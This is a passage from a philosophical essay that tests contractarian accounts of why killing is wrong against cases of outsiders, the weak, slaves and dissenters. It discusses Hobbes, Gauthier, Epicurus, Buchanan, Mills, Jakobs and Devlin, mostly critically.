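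A defender of Hobbes can reply that the sovereign changes people's situation, even if their nature stays the same. Someone who attacked out of fear may stop once he sees that his neighbours no longer dare to attack him, and someone who attacked for gain may stop once he no longer gains by it. This explains why people might keep the peace under an established government, but setting up the government requires a covenant among people who don't yet have one. By Hobbes's own argument, that covenant is void if they distrust one another. He also allows that a sovereign can gain power by conquest, but a conqueror needs followers he can trust.

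The reply works best for the peaceable pair who fight only out of distrust. If something convinced each of them that the other probably wouldn't attack, a lasting peace could begin without any change in what they want. The reply works less well for greedy people who would still gain by attacking.

Gauthier's solution is for people to change their dispositions to become constrained maximizers. According to the entry, many commentators doubt that this works, and Moehler argues that it builds morality into practical reasoning and so abandons traditional contractarianism. Hampton thought people who valued dealing with others only for what they got out of it would probably never learn to keep their agreements. They would need some natural inclination towards morality. But she agreed with Gauthier that moral rules must take account of each person's interests, so that the rules don't demand too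 much self-sacrifice or let people exploit one another.

Hume suggested how such an inclination might grow. As Moehler explains, he thought that people first follow conventions because these generally benefit them, and later come to value them for their own sake. They then keep the rules even when they would gain by breaking them. This plausibly explains why most people would not kill a hermit for a silver cup. But it relies on feelings that some people lack, so it doesn't give the walker a selfish reason to obey the ban.

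### Regret and guilt

Even if self-interest always gave people a reason not to kill, it might be the wrong kind of reason. Nicholas Southwood objects that contractarian morality gives a wrongdoer no reason to feel guilt or remorse. At most, it gives him reason to feel angry or disappointed with himself for acting irrationally. Suppose the walker comes to believe Gauthier's theory and decides that killing the hermit was irrational. He may call himself a fool, as he would after a bad investment, without thinking about the man he killed.

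One reply in the encyclopedia entry is that the theory does take account of other people, because the proviso protects them and the bargaining rule takes into account how much they concede. This is true of the rules the theory recommends, but each person still accepts them for his own benefit. The entry also suggests that Kant's followers face the same objection, since they base morality on the agent's own rationality. But contractualists can say that a rational agent respects other people as equals, and remorse for failing to respect someone is at least about that person.

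The most promising reply uses Gauthier's description of the "liberal individual", whose moral feelings develop through living by fair and mutually beneficial rules. Such a person would be horrified to have killed a hermit, and would feel guilt as well as regret. But this explains how people come to feel guilty without showing that they ought to. If the walker has never developed such feelings, the theory implies only that he would have been better off with them.

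### An agreement that nobody made

Most people have never agreed with their neighbours to give up killing. Hobbes allows that people can show consent through actions, and sometimes silence, as well as words. But it would be strange to tell the hermit's killer that he did wrong because he had once failed to object to a rule. Hume argued that our ancestors' consent does not bind us, so an ancient agreement would not settle the matter either.

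Modern contractarians usually appeal to what people *would* agree to. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. If a woman would have sold her house for a certain price last year, but nobody asked her, a man who offers that price today has no claim on the house.

Gauthier's defenders can accept this. In their view, imagining an agreement is a way of finding out what rational people have reason to do, and those reasons bind them, rather than the imaginary promise. Similarly, a doctor might tell a patient that anyone who understood the risks would take a certain medicine. The patient has reason to take it because it will protect his health, whether or not he agreed to.

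This is the best way to understand a hypothetical contract, but it makes the contract only as strong as the reasons behind it. The people in Gauthier's bargain start from positions that nobody has gained by harming others, and they expect to benefit from one another's restraint. An actual person may have become powerful through violence and may have little to gain from a particular neighbour's goodwill. Telling him that he would have agreed to the ban from a fairer starting point appeals to fairness, which he may not care about. A contractarian who appeals to his interests instead must appeal to the ones he has now, and the walker needs nothing the hermit could offer him except the cup.

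## People outside the bargain: foreigners, the weak and animals

Contractarians have difficulty explaining why the walker owed the hermit anything, since the hermit had no allies to avenge him and nothing the walker wanted except a cup. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, traces this difficulty to the idea of agreement. Contractarians try to protect each person from rules that the person would have good grounds to refuse. But that protection seems to depend on being able to make agreements and having something to offer. Infants, many people with severe disabilities and the very poor may lack one or both.

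The argument for excluding such people runs as follows:

1. People have moral duties to one another only under a bargain that each of them has reason to accept.
2. A self-interested person has reason to bargain only with those who can benefit or harm them.
3. Some people can do neither.
4. So nobody has reason to include these people in the bargain.
5. So nobody owes them anything, including the duty not to kill them.

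A contractarian who accepts this conclusion can still love a disabled daughter or feed a stray dog. But if someone killed the daughter, the contractarian would have to say that the killer wronged her father, or broke the law, and did not wrong her.

Whether self-interest favours peace can depend on how well the other person can defend himself. Suppose killing a weak neighbour and taking his goods would gain you 4, minus 0.5 for risk and effort, while trading with him peacefully would gain you 2. Attacking leaves you with 3.5, so you do better to attack. If he then buys a gun and finds some friends, and the risk and effort of attacking him rise to 3, you would be left with only 1 and should offer him a truce. Peace becomes the better choice once the risk and effort exceed 2, even though his wish to live is no stronger than it was before he bought the gun.

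The example leaves out repeated trade, which can protect a weak person who has something to sell. You can trade with him every year but rob and kill him only once, and two years of trade are worth more than the attack. Somebody who can neither fight nor trade has no such protection, because you gain nothing from peace with that person, so any attack with a net gain leaves you better off.

To have a place in the bargain, a being must offer something that others cannot simply take, so being useful is not always enough. A farmer benefits from his cow, but he doesn't need her consent to milk her.

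### Epicurus and Hermarchus

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, stated this conclusion openly. He thought that the goal of life was pleasure, above all freedom from distress, and that justice began when people made compacts not to harm one another. In *Principal Doctrines, 32*, he adds that there is no justice or injustice with regard to animals that cannot make such compacts, or to peoples who "could not or would not" make them.

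The two English translations printed with the Greek text differ on how justice applies to animals. In R. D. Hicks's version, animals that cannot make compacts "with one another" are without justice, which might mean only that wolves cannot wrong wolves. In Peter Saint-Andre's, there is no justice "with regard to" such animals, which suggests that we cannot wrong wolves. The Greek has a phrase meaning "towards these", which favours Saint-Andre. The choice of translation makes little difference to foreigners, because Epicurus also held that justice was never anything more than a compact. If a traveller's people have no compact with the people he visits, nothing he and they do to each other can be unjust.

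Epicurus treats peoples who refuse to make a compact the same as those who cannot make one. A tribe that refuses because it wants only to be left alone therefore has no more claim in justice than wolves do.

Epicurus's account of secret crimes gives no reason not to harm outsiders. Asmis (2024), in *The Social Contract in Epicureanism*, explains that Epicurus thought injustice was bad only because the wrongdoer always fears being caught, even if he has escaped detection a thousand times. Ancient critics thought he greatly exaggerated this fear. Even if he was right, a man who kills a member of a tribe outside the compact has broken no agreement and has no punishment to fear.

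Hermarchus, a close associate of Epicurus, applied the theory to killing. His account survives because Porphyry, a third-century AD philosopher who wanted people to give up meat, set it out in *On Abstinence* before arguing against it. Boyd, in *Porphyry, De Abstinentia I 7–12*, thinks Porphyry preserved Hermarchus's actual words, since the passage contains a first-person expression that must refer to Hermarchus.

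Hermarchus allowed that people may be reluctant to kill one another because they are alike in body and soul. But he thought lawgivers called killing impious mainly because it did nothing for human life as a whole. Early communities needed their members to help drive off wild animals and hostile men. People who understood this needed no further reason to refrain from killing, and the lawgivers frightened the others with penalties. They punished even accidental killings, to make people more careful.

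The same reasoning led Hermarchus to defend killing animals. He argued that lions and wolves are dangerous, and that even tame animals would do harm if nobody limited their numbers. Sheep would eat what people need, and oxen would do harm with their strength. He said it would have been good to extend justice to animals if they could have agreed with people that neither would kill the other. Since animals cannot reason, he argued, people can protect themselves only by remaining free to kill them.

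Hermarchus gives a community good reason to protect anyone who can fight or raise a child, but a bedridden old man can do neither. Hermarchus also appeals to the likeness between human beings, which would cover the old man, but he gives it only a secondary role, and it is unrelated to any compact.

### Hobbes on people who are not subjects

In *Of Punishments and Rewards*, Hobbes argues that a commonwealth may harm innocent foreigners for its own good because people who are not subjects are enemies unless a covenant has ended the enmity. The original right of nature still applies between enemies, so a state may make war on those it judges capable of hurting it. In war "the sword judgeth not", and the victor need not distinguish the guilty from the innocent, or show mercy except where it benefits his own people.

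This defence is incomplete, because Hobbes permits harm to *any* innocent person who is not a subject but justifies it by the right to make war on people who might be dangerous. That reason does not apply to a shepherd in a distant country whom nobody thinks capable of hurting the commonwealth. To include him, Hobbes has to rely on his more general claim that nobody does wrong by using whatever might help to preserve his own life. Even then, a sovereign could not have the shepherd killed for amusement, because Hobbes permits the harm only if it brings some benefit.

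Hobbes gives this permission to commonwealths, and a sovereign can forbid his subjects to kill abroad on their own account. A corporal who disobeys breaks his covenant with the other subjects. But by Hobbes's definition he does the villager damage and no injury, because the two of them never made a covenant.

### Creatures who cannot resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume (1751) imagined a rational species living among human beings but too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He concluded that the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us. He also thought they could not own anything, since they would possess only what we chose to leave them.

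Hume regarded humanity, by which he meant kindness or compassion, as a real moral demand that does not come from a bargain, so he would reject the first premise of the exclusion argument. Cruelty to the weak would be a vice. But the weak would have no right they could claim, and a person at the mercy of people who feel no compassion has good reason to want one.

He thought people already stood in this relation to animals. He also remarked that Europeans' great superiority in power over American Indians had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and to abandon every restraint of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests that the Europeans were mistaken. But if weakness puts such creatures outside justice, an invader could try to put people there too by disarming them.

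Gauthier accepted the exclusion more bluntly, writing in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". According to Cook, Gauthier thinks that when his theory conflicts with our moral convictions, we should doubt the convictions. Cook adds that anyone who considers how little people do about poverty, or for severely disabled people, may at least admire Gauthier's honesty.

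But this neglect is a fact about positive morality, the morality people actually practise. It may show that people in rich countries act as if they owed the poor nothing, and many would be ashamed to hear their conduct described that way. Gauthier needs a reason to think they really owe nothing, and the only one his theory supplies is that they would gain nothing from an agreement with the poor.

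### James Buchanan's slave contract

The economist James Buchanan considered what agreement the strong might reach with people who are too weak to defend themselves but strong enough to work. *The Limits of Liberty* (Buchanan 1975) begins with two people on an island without law. Each divides his time between producing goods, guarding them and stealing from the other. Once neither can do better by changing only his own behaviour, both can gain by agreeing to spend less time on defence and theft.

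Buchanan wanted this result to hold even when people are unequal. In one of his examples, a poor producer lives better by stealing than he could by working, and he will not agree to respect property until the richer producer gives him some goods. The bargain rewards him for his ability to steal, so somebody who could neither produce nor steal would receive nothing.

If the differences are greater still, the strong may be able to kill the weak. But Buchanan points out that they may prefer to let the weak work and seize what they produce. The two sides might then agree to "something similar to the slave contract". The weak would work for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence, and both would save the effort of fighting. Buchanan admits that this may seem a "somewhat tortuous interpretation" of slavery, but he wanted his theory to cover every institution.

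Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, stresses that Buchanan was explaining slavery, not defending it. Buchanan called slavery self-evidently unfair and denied that it was a voluntary agreement. The political theorist Carole Pateman nevertheless saw the example as an embarrassment for contract theory, because it shows very unequal people agreeing to a society of masters and slaves. Meadowcroft replies that Buchanan meant to show exactly this, that a very unequal starting point can lead to slavery.

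Gauthier objected that slaves would walk away if their masters removed the chains and dismissed the guards. Buchanan answered that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative, and that a slave who could not survive independently has none. He applied this even to people the master had captured by force, because they could not feasibly live independently while the master was there. This is unconvincing because the master is the reason the captive has no alternative, so the lack of one cannot show that the arrangement is not coercive.

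Buchanan's approach also makes it awkward to justify abolishing slavery. He thought that reforms of basic institutions should have the consent of everyone whose rights they change, with compensation where necessary. As Meadowcroft and others have argued, this seems to give slave owners a veto. Britain paid its slave owners when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, and one can defend the payment as better than a war. It is much harder to defend the idea that the slaves would have had to remain enslaved if their owners had refused the money.

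Meadowcroft proposes adding a right to leave any arrangement one finds intolerable. This would free people who can leave and support themselves, but it would do little for an infant or a paralysed man. Even in Buchanan's original bargain, a captive whose work was worth less than his food would have had nothing to offer.

### Protection through other people

Lucretius, a Roman poet and follower of Epicurus, describes an agreement that also protects the weak. Asmis explains that, in his account of early society, neighbours who wanted neither to harm nor to suffer harm made compacts that included pity for one another's weak children and wives. Infants are protected without having to bargain for themselves, because each man wants to protect his own family and can offer to spare his neighbour's in return.

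This considerably widens the ban on killing, and has probably protected many dependent people in practice. But it protects a child only as a member of somebody's household. An unclaimed orphan, or an old woman who has outlived her relatives, has nobody to request her inclusion. If the neighbours pity them too, that is a reason to spare them whether or not there is a compact.

The philosopher Andrew Cohen tries to derive direct moral standing from this kind of agreement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on contractarianism, Bob will make a contract with Jane only if she grants standing to his dog, Rosko. If Jane accepts and later hurts Rosko, she violates a duty to Bob and a separate duty to Rosko. Bob could make the same demand for a disabled brother.

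Julia Tanner objects that such standing depends on what other people happen to care about. Contractors might include dogs but not rats, and might protect even dogs only when it suited them. To test her point, suppose that Bob grows tired of Rosko, and he and Jane agree to drop the clause. If Rosko loses his standing, it is hard to believe that Jane ever owed her duty to him. If he keeps it, something other than the agreement must now support it.

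Jane may also ask for a concession in return for the clause, and the more Bob loves Rosko, the more he will give up. The entry reports Susan Dimock's related worry that bargaining lets people exploit others' fellow feeling. She thinks women are particularly at risk, because many cultures train them to put other people's welfare before their own. Eva Kittay adds that contractors will tend to underestimate the needs of those who care for dependent people.

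Christopher Morris explores a way for many people to act together. Cook describes a society whose members refuse to cooperate with anyone who denies moral standing to children or severely disabled people. Even a selfish man then has a reason to spare them, since he will lose his business partners if he doesn't. But the boycott's organizers give up profitable dealings for the sake of others, so they must already care. Cook concludes that their bargain no longer rests strictly on mutual advantage, and that the weak still depend on other people's concern.

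### Gauthier's proviso and the helpless

Gauthier's proviso against bettering oneself by making others worse off might seem to protect people outside the bargain without any third party. A killer makes his victim worse off than she would have been without him, whether or not she can contribute anything. If everyone had to respect the proviso towards everyone else, it would protect hermits, foreigners and the weak.

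However, Gauthier defends the proviso as a condition of lasting cooperation, and the walker does not want the hermit's cooperation. A contractarian can hold that the proviso still binds the walker, but must then treat a ban on harming others as a moral principle that comes before any bargain.

Even if the proviso covered everyone, it would also fail to forbid letting some people die. A stranger who finds an abandoned baby and walks on does not make it worse off than it would have been without him. According to the encyclopedia entry, people who start without any history of domination still differ in talents and abilities, so the more capable could come to dominate the rest.

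### Insurance and trust

Lawrence Becker replies that far fewer people are unable to contribute than critics suppose. Many disabled people already work, and others could if employers and governments adapted workplaces or paid for rehabilitation. Everyone else benefits when disabled people work. He also counts caregivers as contributors because others benefit from their work. Within its limits, this is a strong reply, because a person's inability to contribute is often partly the result of how other people have arranged work and support.

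Becker proposes social insurance for people who will never be able to contribute, as the encyclopedia entry explains. Anyone might become disabled, so everyone has a reason to pay for decent care for those who need it. The premium is hard to set, however. Suppose care costs 100 a year. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of needing it would pay 1 for fair cover, and someone with a 20 per cent chance would pay 20. A person who already needs care would have to pay the full 100 and so would gain nothing from the insurance. If everyone paid the same, healthy people would subsidize the others, and those who knew they were healthy would want to leave.

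People might accept equal premiums if they did not know their own condition. But self-interested contractors do know it, and the entry doubts that a contractarian can justify keeping that knowledge from them. A contractualist could instead argue that nobody could reasonably reject equal premiums.

Healthy people give up much less by accepting a ban on killing than by providing lifelong care, so they have more reason to support a ban that covers disabled people. Self-interest still wouldn't give them a reason to protect every disabled person. An adult who fears a stroke needs a rule that protects people who *become* disabled, but not one that protects people born with a disability.

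Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers think contractarians have concentrated too much on threats and bargaining power. Agreements work best when people trust one another, because they then need to do less to make each other comply. Someone who relies on others for daily care can put aside the fear of betrayal or neglect and trust her carers. By doing so, she helps create a climate of trust, and so contributes to society even if she never earns money.

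Francis and Silvers have noticed that the example of the weak neighbour leaves out some benefits of protecting dependent people. People who live with a dependent relative often say they receive a great deal from the relationship, and a society in which nobody could safely be helpless would be frightening. But a person in a permanent coma cannot choose to trust anyone, and a newborn nobody has met has not yet affected any climate of trust. Francis and Silvers also have to assume that people who become cooperative lose their willingness to cheat, yet a nurse who could secretly smother a patient and inherit his house might still be tempted. Gauthier's critics found this assumption the hardest part of his theory to believe.

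### Games that protect people who never contribute

Peter Vanderschraaf questions whether a self-interested agreement can benefit only those who contribute to it. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) describes Vanderschraaf's theory of justice as a set of principles that rational, self-interested people would choose when their interests partly conflict. People who can sometimes help and sometimes need help can have reason to keep giving without an immediate return. Vanderschraaf uses a repeated game to show that this practice can include people who only ever receive help.

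In a simplified version, two people in a group of ten can never help anyone. Each of the ten needs help once a year, and each time the recipient gains 3 and the helper loses 1. Suppose the eight able people follow the rule "help everyone, except someone able who has refused to help". They share the ten acts of help equally, so on average each loses 1.25 a year by helping and gains 3 from being helped, for a net gain of 1.75.

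Suppose one of the eight considers refusing to help. He could save at most 1.25 this year, but nobody would help him afterwards. If the arrangement has an even chance of continuing after each year, he can expect to lose 1.75 in later years. He therefore does better to keep helping, even when the person he helps can never repay him. A similar rule could protect weak people from violence if the others stopped protecting anyone who attacked a weak person.

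This shows that self-interested people can have a stable rule protecting those who contribute nothing. But the eight could also agree to help only one another. Each would then give 1 and receive 3, for a gain of 2, and by the same reasoning nobody would gain by refusing. The second rule is just as stable, and everyone with any power does better under it.

*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (2022) separates the objection that such a theory *cannot* protect vulnerable people from the objection that it does not *guarantee* their protection. A single working example answers the first objection but not the second, which is more serious for a theory of what is wrong with killing. If a society had adopted the narrower rule, its members would have let the two die while keeping to a stable and mutually beneficial practice, and the theory gives no reason to say that doing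 so would have wronged the two.

The game also depends on people finding out who has refused. If everyone thinks a helpless patient died naturally, nobody will withdraw help from the man who killed her.

Cook has the opposite worry, that morality might cover almost anything if people no longer had to contribute. He would rather lower the level of ability needed to make an agreement. An adult and a small child who put away toys together share a goal, take turns and come to rely on each other, though the child could not negotiate a contract. Cook thinks this kind of cooperation can create duties between them, and that many people with cognitive disabilities are capable of it.

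Cook's proposal treats a child as a partner in a relationship, not as somebody else's dependant. But it belongs to contractualism, since he looks for relationships of mutual recognition and no longer tries to start from self-interest. He also accepts that it excludes people in a persistent vegetative state and many kinds of animals. And a killer who has never met a child shares no goals with her, so Cook would have to base her protection on her *ability* to share them.

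### Foreigners, treaties and civilians in war

Contractarians can often include foreigners in the bargain more easily than the weak, because two people could gain by trading or by leaving each other alone whatever their nationalities. Hobbes, too, thought covenants could end the enmity between people of different commonwealths.

Governments can also bargain for their citizens. A state may promise to protect visitors from another country in return for the same protection for its own people, so a frail tourist benefits from her government's strength. This is Lucretius's compact on an international scale, and it too leaves some people unprotected. A stateless person has no government to bargain for her, and a powerful country may see little advantage in a treaty with a poor and distant one.

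War is a harder test, since the two sides are already trying to kill each other. In "Conventions and the Morality of War" (1975), George Mavrodes disputed the usual view that soldiers should spare civilians because civilians are innocent. He argued that a conscript may hate the war he is fighting in, while a civilian at home may support it enthusiastically.

Mavrodes imagined a world in which countries settled their disputes by single combat between two champions. Far fewer people would die, but a country that sent only one man against an invading army would lose. The duty to rely on a champion would therefore depend on a shared practice. He thought the special protection of civilians was a similar convention that makes wars less terrible.

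This explains why even bitter enemies can gain from restraint, and why each side watches the other so closely. It also makes the protection fragile, because if only one side has bombers, that side gives up an advantage by sparing the other's cities and gets nothing comparable in return. Mavrodes did not think that every duty depends on a convention, so he could still say that bombing the cities would be wrong, but he would need a reason other than the convention.

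Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman give a fuller contractarian account in *War by Agreement* (2019). They argue that states and soldiers have accepted rules of war that are fair and benefit both sides. Under these rules, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, even if their cause is just, while civilians remain protected.

Benbaji and Statman assume that people have moral rights before any agreement, and that accepting the rules changes the distribution of those rights. Their theory is therefore much better at explaining what is wrong with killing a foreign child, who had a right to life before anybody negotiated about war. But the agreement does not create that right, so their account does not support the view that *all* duties come from bargains.

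### The racial contract

In the exclusion argument, people are already weak when they come to the bargain. Charles Mills, a Jamaican philosopher, saw something different in European and American history. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), he argued that white people had made an actual agreement, sometimes explicit but more often implicit, to maintain their supremacy over everyone else. The signs he found of it included papal pronouncements, slave codes and colonial laws.

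The encyclopedia entry distinguishes three kinds of terms in this contract. The moral terms required white people to value one another's lives more highly than other people's. The political terms kept power away from non-white people, and the terms about knowledge required the parties to see themselves as intellectually superior. The idea builds on Pateman's earlier argument that men had made an implicit contract to dominate women.

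In Mills's account, the parties to the contract excluded people who grew cotton and sugar and whose land made others rich. The parties agreed to take this labor and land without paying for them, and the agreement helped to make the excluded people powerless. The masters in Hart's slave society kept their power in much the same way.

A contractarian can reply that such a contract is irrational. As the entry points out, a mutually advantageous agreement should include everyone who can receive and return benefits, and the people Mills and Pateman discuss plainly can. Gauthier also condemned relationships in which one side exploits the other's affections. The reply shows that a society wastes talent and effort when it oppresses people, but not that the oppressors would gain by stopping. A planter who paid wages might well have been poorer, even if the country as a whole had been richer.

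Pateman concluded that contract theory essentially permits domination. Mills thought it could be repaired, and he used it to consider reparations for slavery. He wanted the parties to start from existing injustices and ask how to end them. But his parties regard one another as moral equals from the start, so the entry classifies this part of his theory as contractualist.

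## Dissenters: rebels against the contract and nonconformists

Most dissenters have something to bargain with. A heretic or an anarchist can fight, work and trade, so her neighbours have as much to gain from peace with her as with anyone else. She is in danger because of what she believes or how she lives. Some writers hold that a person who rejects the social contract gives up its protection. Others hold that shared moral beliefs keep a society together, so its members may suppress people who depart from those beliefs, even if they hurt nobody.

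### Hobbes on the outvoted minority

Hobbes, in *Leviathan. The Second Part*, imagines people meeting to found a commonwealth, where the majority chooses a ruler and a minority objects. He says that each objector must now accept everything the ruler does "or else justly be destroyed by the rest". A man who joined the meeting voluntarily tacitly agreed to abide by the majority's decision, so he breaks a covenant if he protests. A man who never joined, and whose consent nobody asked for, is still in the state of war, where anyone may kill him without injustice.

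The argument about joining is partly right, because someone who votes but means to obey only if he wins is treating the others unfairly. But Hobbes goes much further, concluding that the man has agreed never to protest against any later decree and that the others may kill him if he does.

The argument about the state of war applies to everyone because it requires no consent. But it shows only that the killer does no injustice, which is not a reason to kill. Suppose a farmer refuses to recognise the new king but stays on his land and bothers nobody. His neighbours gain nothing by killing him, and Hobbes's first law of nature requires them to seek peace wherever they can hope for it.

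Hobbes would answer that dissent is rarely so harmless. He says bees and ants live together without a government partly because none of them thinks itself wiser than the rest, whereas many people think they could govern better than their rulers, and their attempts at reform lead to civil war. Since people act on their opinions, he gives the sovereign the right to decide which doctrines threaten peace and to have books examined before publication. He is especially hard on people who justify disobedience by claiming a covenant with God, a claim he calls an evident lie. Hobbes published *Leviathan* two years after the execution of Charles I and had good reason to take religious and political quarrels seriously, but the danger that some dissenters will start a war is not a reason to kill the farmer.

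### Subjects who become enemies

In *Of Punishments and Rewards*, Hobbes extends the argument to people who were once subjects. A subject who deliberately denies the sovereign's authority "by fact, or word" becomes an enemy, and the sovereign may treat him however he likes, regardless of the legal penalty for treason. Hobbes reasons that legal penalties are for subjects, so a rebel who denies being a subject also denies that those penalties apply to him.

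Hobbes gives ordinary criminals much more protection than rebels. He says that officials commit an act of hostility, not punishment, if they harm someone without first condemning him publicly, exceed the penalty stated in the law, or penalise an act that was legal when he did it. So if a burglar kills a householder but never questions the king's authority, the king must try him and keep to the legal penalty in order to punish him as a subject. The king does not have to do either for a pamphleteer who has never hurt anyone but writes that the king has no right to rule.

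This is a strange result for a theory in which people make the contract to escape violent death. Each gives up the right to kill on condition that the others do too. Unlike the burglar, the pamphleteer has kept to that condition. She rejects the authority that enforces the ban on killing, but she has not broken the ban, and her neighbours' safety depends on whether people break it. To make her an enemy, Hobbes must also claim that people who deny the sovereign's authority will sooner or later bring back the war. That may be true of a general with an army, but it is a prediction about particular people, and the terms of the contract cannot establish it.

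Hobbes also allows the sovereign to take vengeance on a rebel's descendants, "to the third and fourth generation", while admitting that they are innocent. He argues that rebellion is a return to war, so innocence protects a rebel's family no more than it protects foreign enemies. But an unborn grandchild has not renounced anything or fought anyone. The threat might deter her grandfather, but that would be a reason of policy, unrelated to any contract she made or broke.

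A state that treats rebels as enemies also weakens its grounds for calling their killings murder. If a rebel is no longer a subject, his killing of a soldier looks like an act of war. The defendant in *Regina v Adebolajo* made a similar claim, but the English courts refused to let his own view of his allegiance decide the matter and tried him for murder under the same law as anyone else. A government cannot consistently say both that a man has left the contract, so that it owes him nothing, and that his later killings break it. Hobbes can say that the man broke his covenant by rebelling, but for anything the man does after that, Hobbes can appeal only to the right of war.

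### Can someone rebel who never consented?

Hobbes describes rebels as people who had become subjects "by their own acts". But most people were simply born where they live. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or even travels freely on its highways tacitly consents to obey its government while there. Hume replied that one might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on his ship, even though others carried him aboard while he slept and he would have to jump into the sea to leave.

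Jean-Jacques Rousseau says in *The Social Contract* (1762) that people who oppose the compact when it is made remain outside it, as "foreigners among citizens", but do not invalidate it. Once the state exists, he counts living there as consent. He adds in a note that this applies only to a free state, since elsewhere a man may stay because of his family or property, or because he has nowhere else to go.

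A person who has never consented, even tacitly, is better described as an outsider living among members than as a rebel. The difference hardly matters for Hobbes, because he holds that anyone may kill an outsider or a rebel without injustice. But people who think it wrong to kill a harmless foreigner have no reason to think differently about a harmless outsider born next door. They need an explanation of why both killings are wrong that does not depend on the victim's having joined the contract.

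### Locke and Rousseau on the murderer as an enemy

Locke believed that a law of nature, which comes from God and reason can discover, forbids people to harm one another even where there is no government. A murderer breaks this law whether or not he ever agreed to anything. He has "declared war against all mankind" by his violence, and people may destroy him "as a lion or a tyger".

Locke's language is as fierce as Hobbes's, but he applies it to different people. He thinks a murderer forfeits his life because of what he did to somebody, so a peaceful pamphleteer does not forfeit hers. Locke also says that a violent father forfeits only his own life, not his children's. His comparison of murderers to lions is less helpful. People shoot a lion because it is dangerous, not because they think it guilty. Yet Locke also wants penalties in proportion to the offence, which makes sense only for someone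 who could have known better. And if danger is the reason for killing, the comparison gives no reason to kill a murderer who is now old, sorry and harmless.

In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), Locke defended freedom of worship but would not extend it to atheists, because he thought that promises and oaths, "the bonds of human society", had no hold on them. He excluded them for their beliefs rather than for violence or any other act, and he was wrong about the consequences. Courts and markets work well today in countries where many people do not believe in God.

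In Book II, chapter 5 of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau says that people, to avoid being murdered, agree to die if they become murderers themselves. He adds that every criminal, by attacking the rights that society protects, becomes "a rebel and a traitor" and stops being a member of the state. In his view, the state then puts him to death as an enemy rather than as a citizen.

These explanations do not fit together well. If the murderer dies under terms he accepted, he is still a party to the contract, but if he is no longer a member, his earlier agreement cannot justify killing him now. Rousseau's appeal to war is also hard to reconcile with Book I, where he says that nobody has a right to kill enemy soldiers once they have surrendered, since a prisoner on trial has surrendered in every relevant sense. Perhaps Rousseau noticed the problem, because he ends by saying that the state may not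 execute anyone it can safely leave alive, even as an example. This limit is humane, but it makes danger the deciding factor, so calling the murderer a traitor or an enemy adds little to the justification.

### Jakobs's criminal law for enemies

The German criminal lawyer Günther Jakobs revived the distinction between citizens and enemies. In 1985 he used the term "enemy criminal law" (*Feindstrafrecht*) largely to criticise statutes that punished people long before they had done any harm. By 2004 he was arguing that a state needs such a law for some offenders. He thought that a court punishing an ordinary thief treats the thief as a citizen who has broken a rule, and that the punishment confirms that the rule still holds. A committed terrorist gives others no reason to expect that he will ever obey, and Jakobs held that someone who offers no such assurance cannot expect the state to treat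 him fully as a person. In Jakobs's view, the state may fight him as a danger, by punishing preparations early and severely and by restricting his rights as a defendant.

Jakobs rejected Rousseau's view that every criminal is an enemy. A thief owes his victim compensation and may one day return to ordinary life, and both presuppose that he still belongs to the legal community. Jakobs was closer to Hobbes, who kept most criminals inside the law and put only rebels outside it.

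Jakobs's critics objected that a legal system cannot treat some human beings as less than persons, particularly in Germany, where the constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. The Spanish lawyer Manuel Cancio Meliá called enemy criminal law a contradiction in terms. The Argentine jurist Eugenio Raúl Zaffaroni argued that the category of "enemy" has no place in a state under the rule of law. In practice, the police and courts also have to decide who is an enemy before they know what he has done or would do, and anyone they wrongly label an enemy will have fewer means of proving the mistake.

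Jakobs was right that some people remain dangerous regardless of the law, but this does not mean they lose their standing as persons. Doctors may confine a patient with a deadly infection who refuses every precaution, but they still owe the patient decent treatment as a person. A state can confine a terrorist on the same grounds, and try him for what he did, without declaring him an enemy.

### Devlin's argument from shared morality

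Jakobs's enemies at least threaten to hurt people. Patrick Devlin, who was then a High Court judge, defended the use of criminal law against people who hurt nobody. In 1957 the Wolfenden Committee had recommended that Parliament stop treating private sex between consenting men as a crime. The committee thought that people needed a private realm in which even immoral behaviour was "not the law's business". Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, replied that no such realm exists. His argument runs roughly as follows:

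1. A society is a community of ideas, including ideas about how its members should live.
2. If its members no longer share such ideas, the society disintegrates.
3. A society may use its laws to protect whatever it needs in order to exist.
4. Any kind of immorality, even in private, is capable of weakening the shared morality.
5. So no kind of immorality is in principle beyond the reach of the law.

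Devlin supports the first two steps with the example of marriage. He says England adopted monogamy because it was Christian, but monogamy is now part of the house everyone lives in, and nobody could remove it without bringing the house down. A non-Christian who wants to live there has to accept it. He supports the third step by analogy with treason. A state needs an established government, so it punishes treason without considering whether the rebels might be right. Devlin thinks an established morality is just as necessary, and concludes that "there can be no theoretical limits to legislation against immorality".

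Devlin also argued that English law was already enforcing morality for its own sake. A man who kills someone at the victim's request is guilty of murder, although he is no danger to people who do not ask to die. Devlin thought the only explanation was that the killer threatens the sanctity of human life, a principle on which society rests. Hart answered that Parliament may want to protect people from their own decisions, as it does when it restricts the sale of drugs. Another possible reason for the rule is that it is hard to prove, after a death, that the victim really consented. Devlin's explanation may still be why judges and legislators kept the rule, but it is not the only possible one.

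Nonconformists are vulnerable because of the fourth step. Devlin admits that a man who gets drunk every night at home may harm no one but himself. But he asks what sort of society it would be if a quarter or half of the population did the same. Widespread drunkenness would leave a lot of work undone and many children neglected, but this does not show that one drunkard weakens society. Similarly, nobody regards a single monk as a threat to the nation, though there would soon be a serious shortage of children if half the population became celibate monks and nuns.

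### Devlin's restraints

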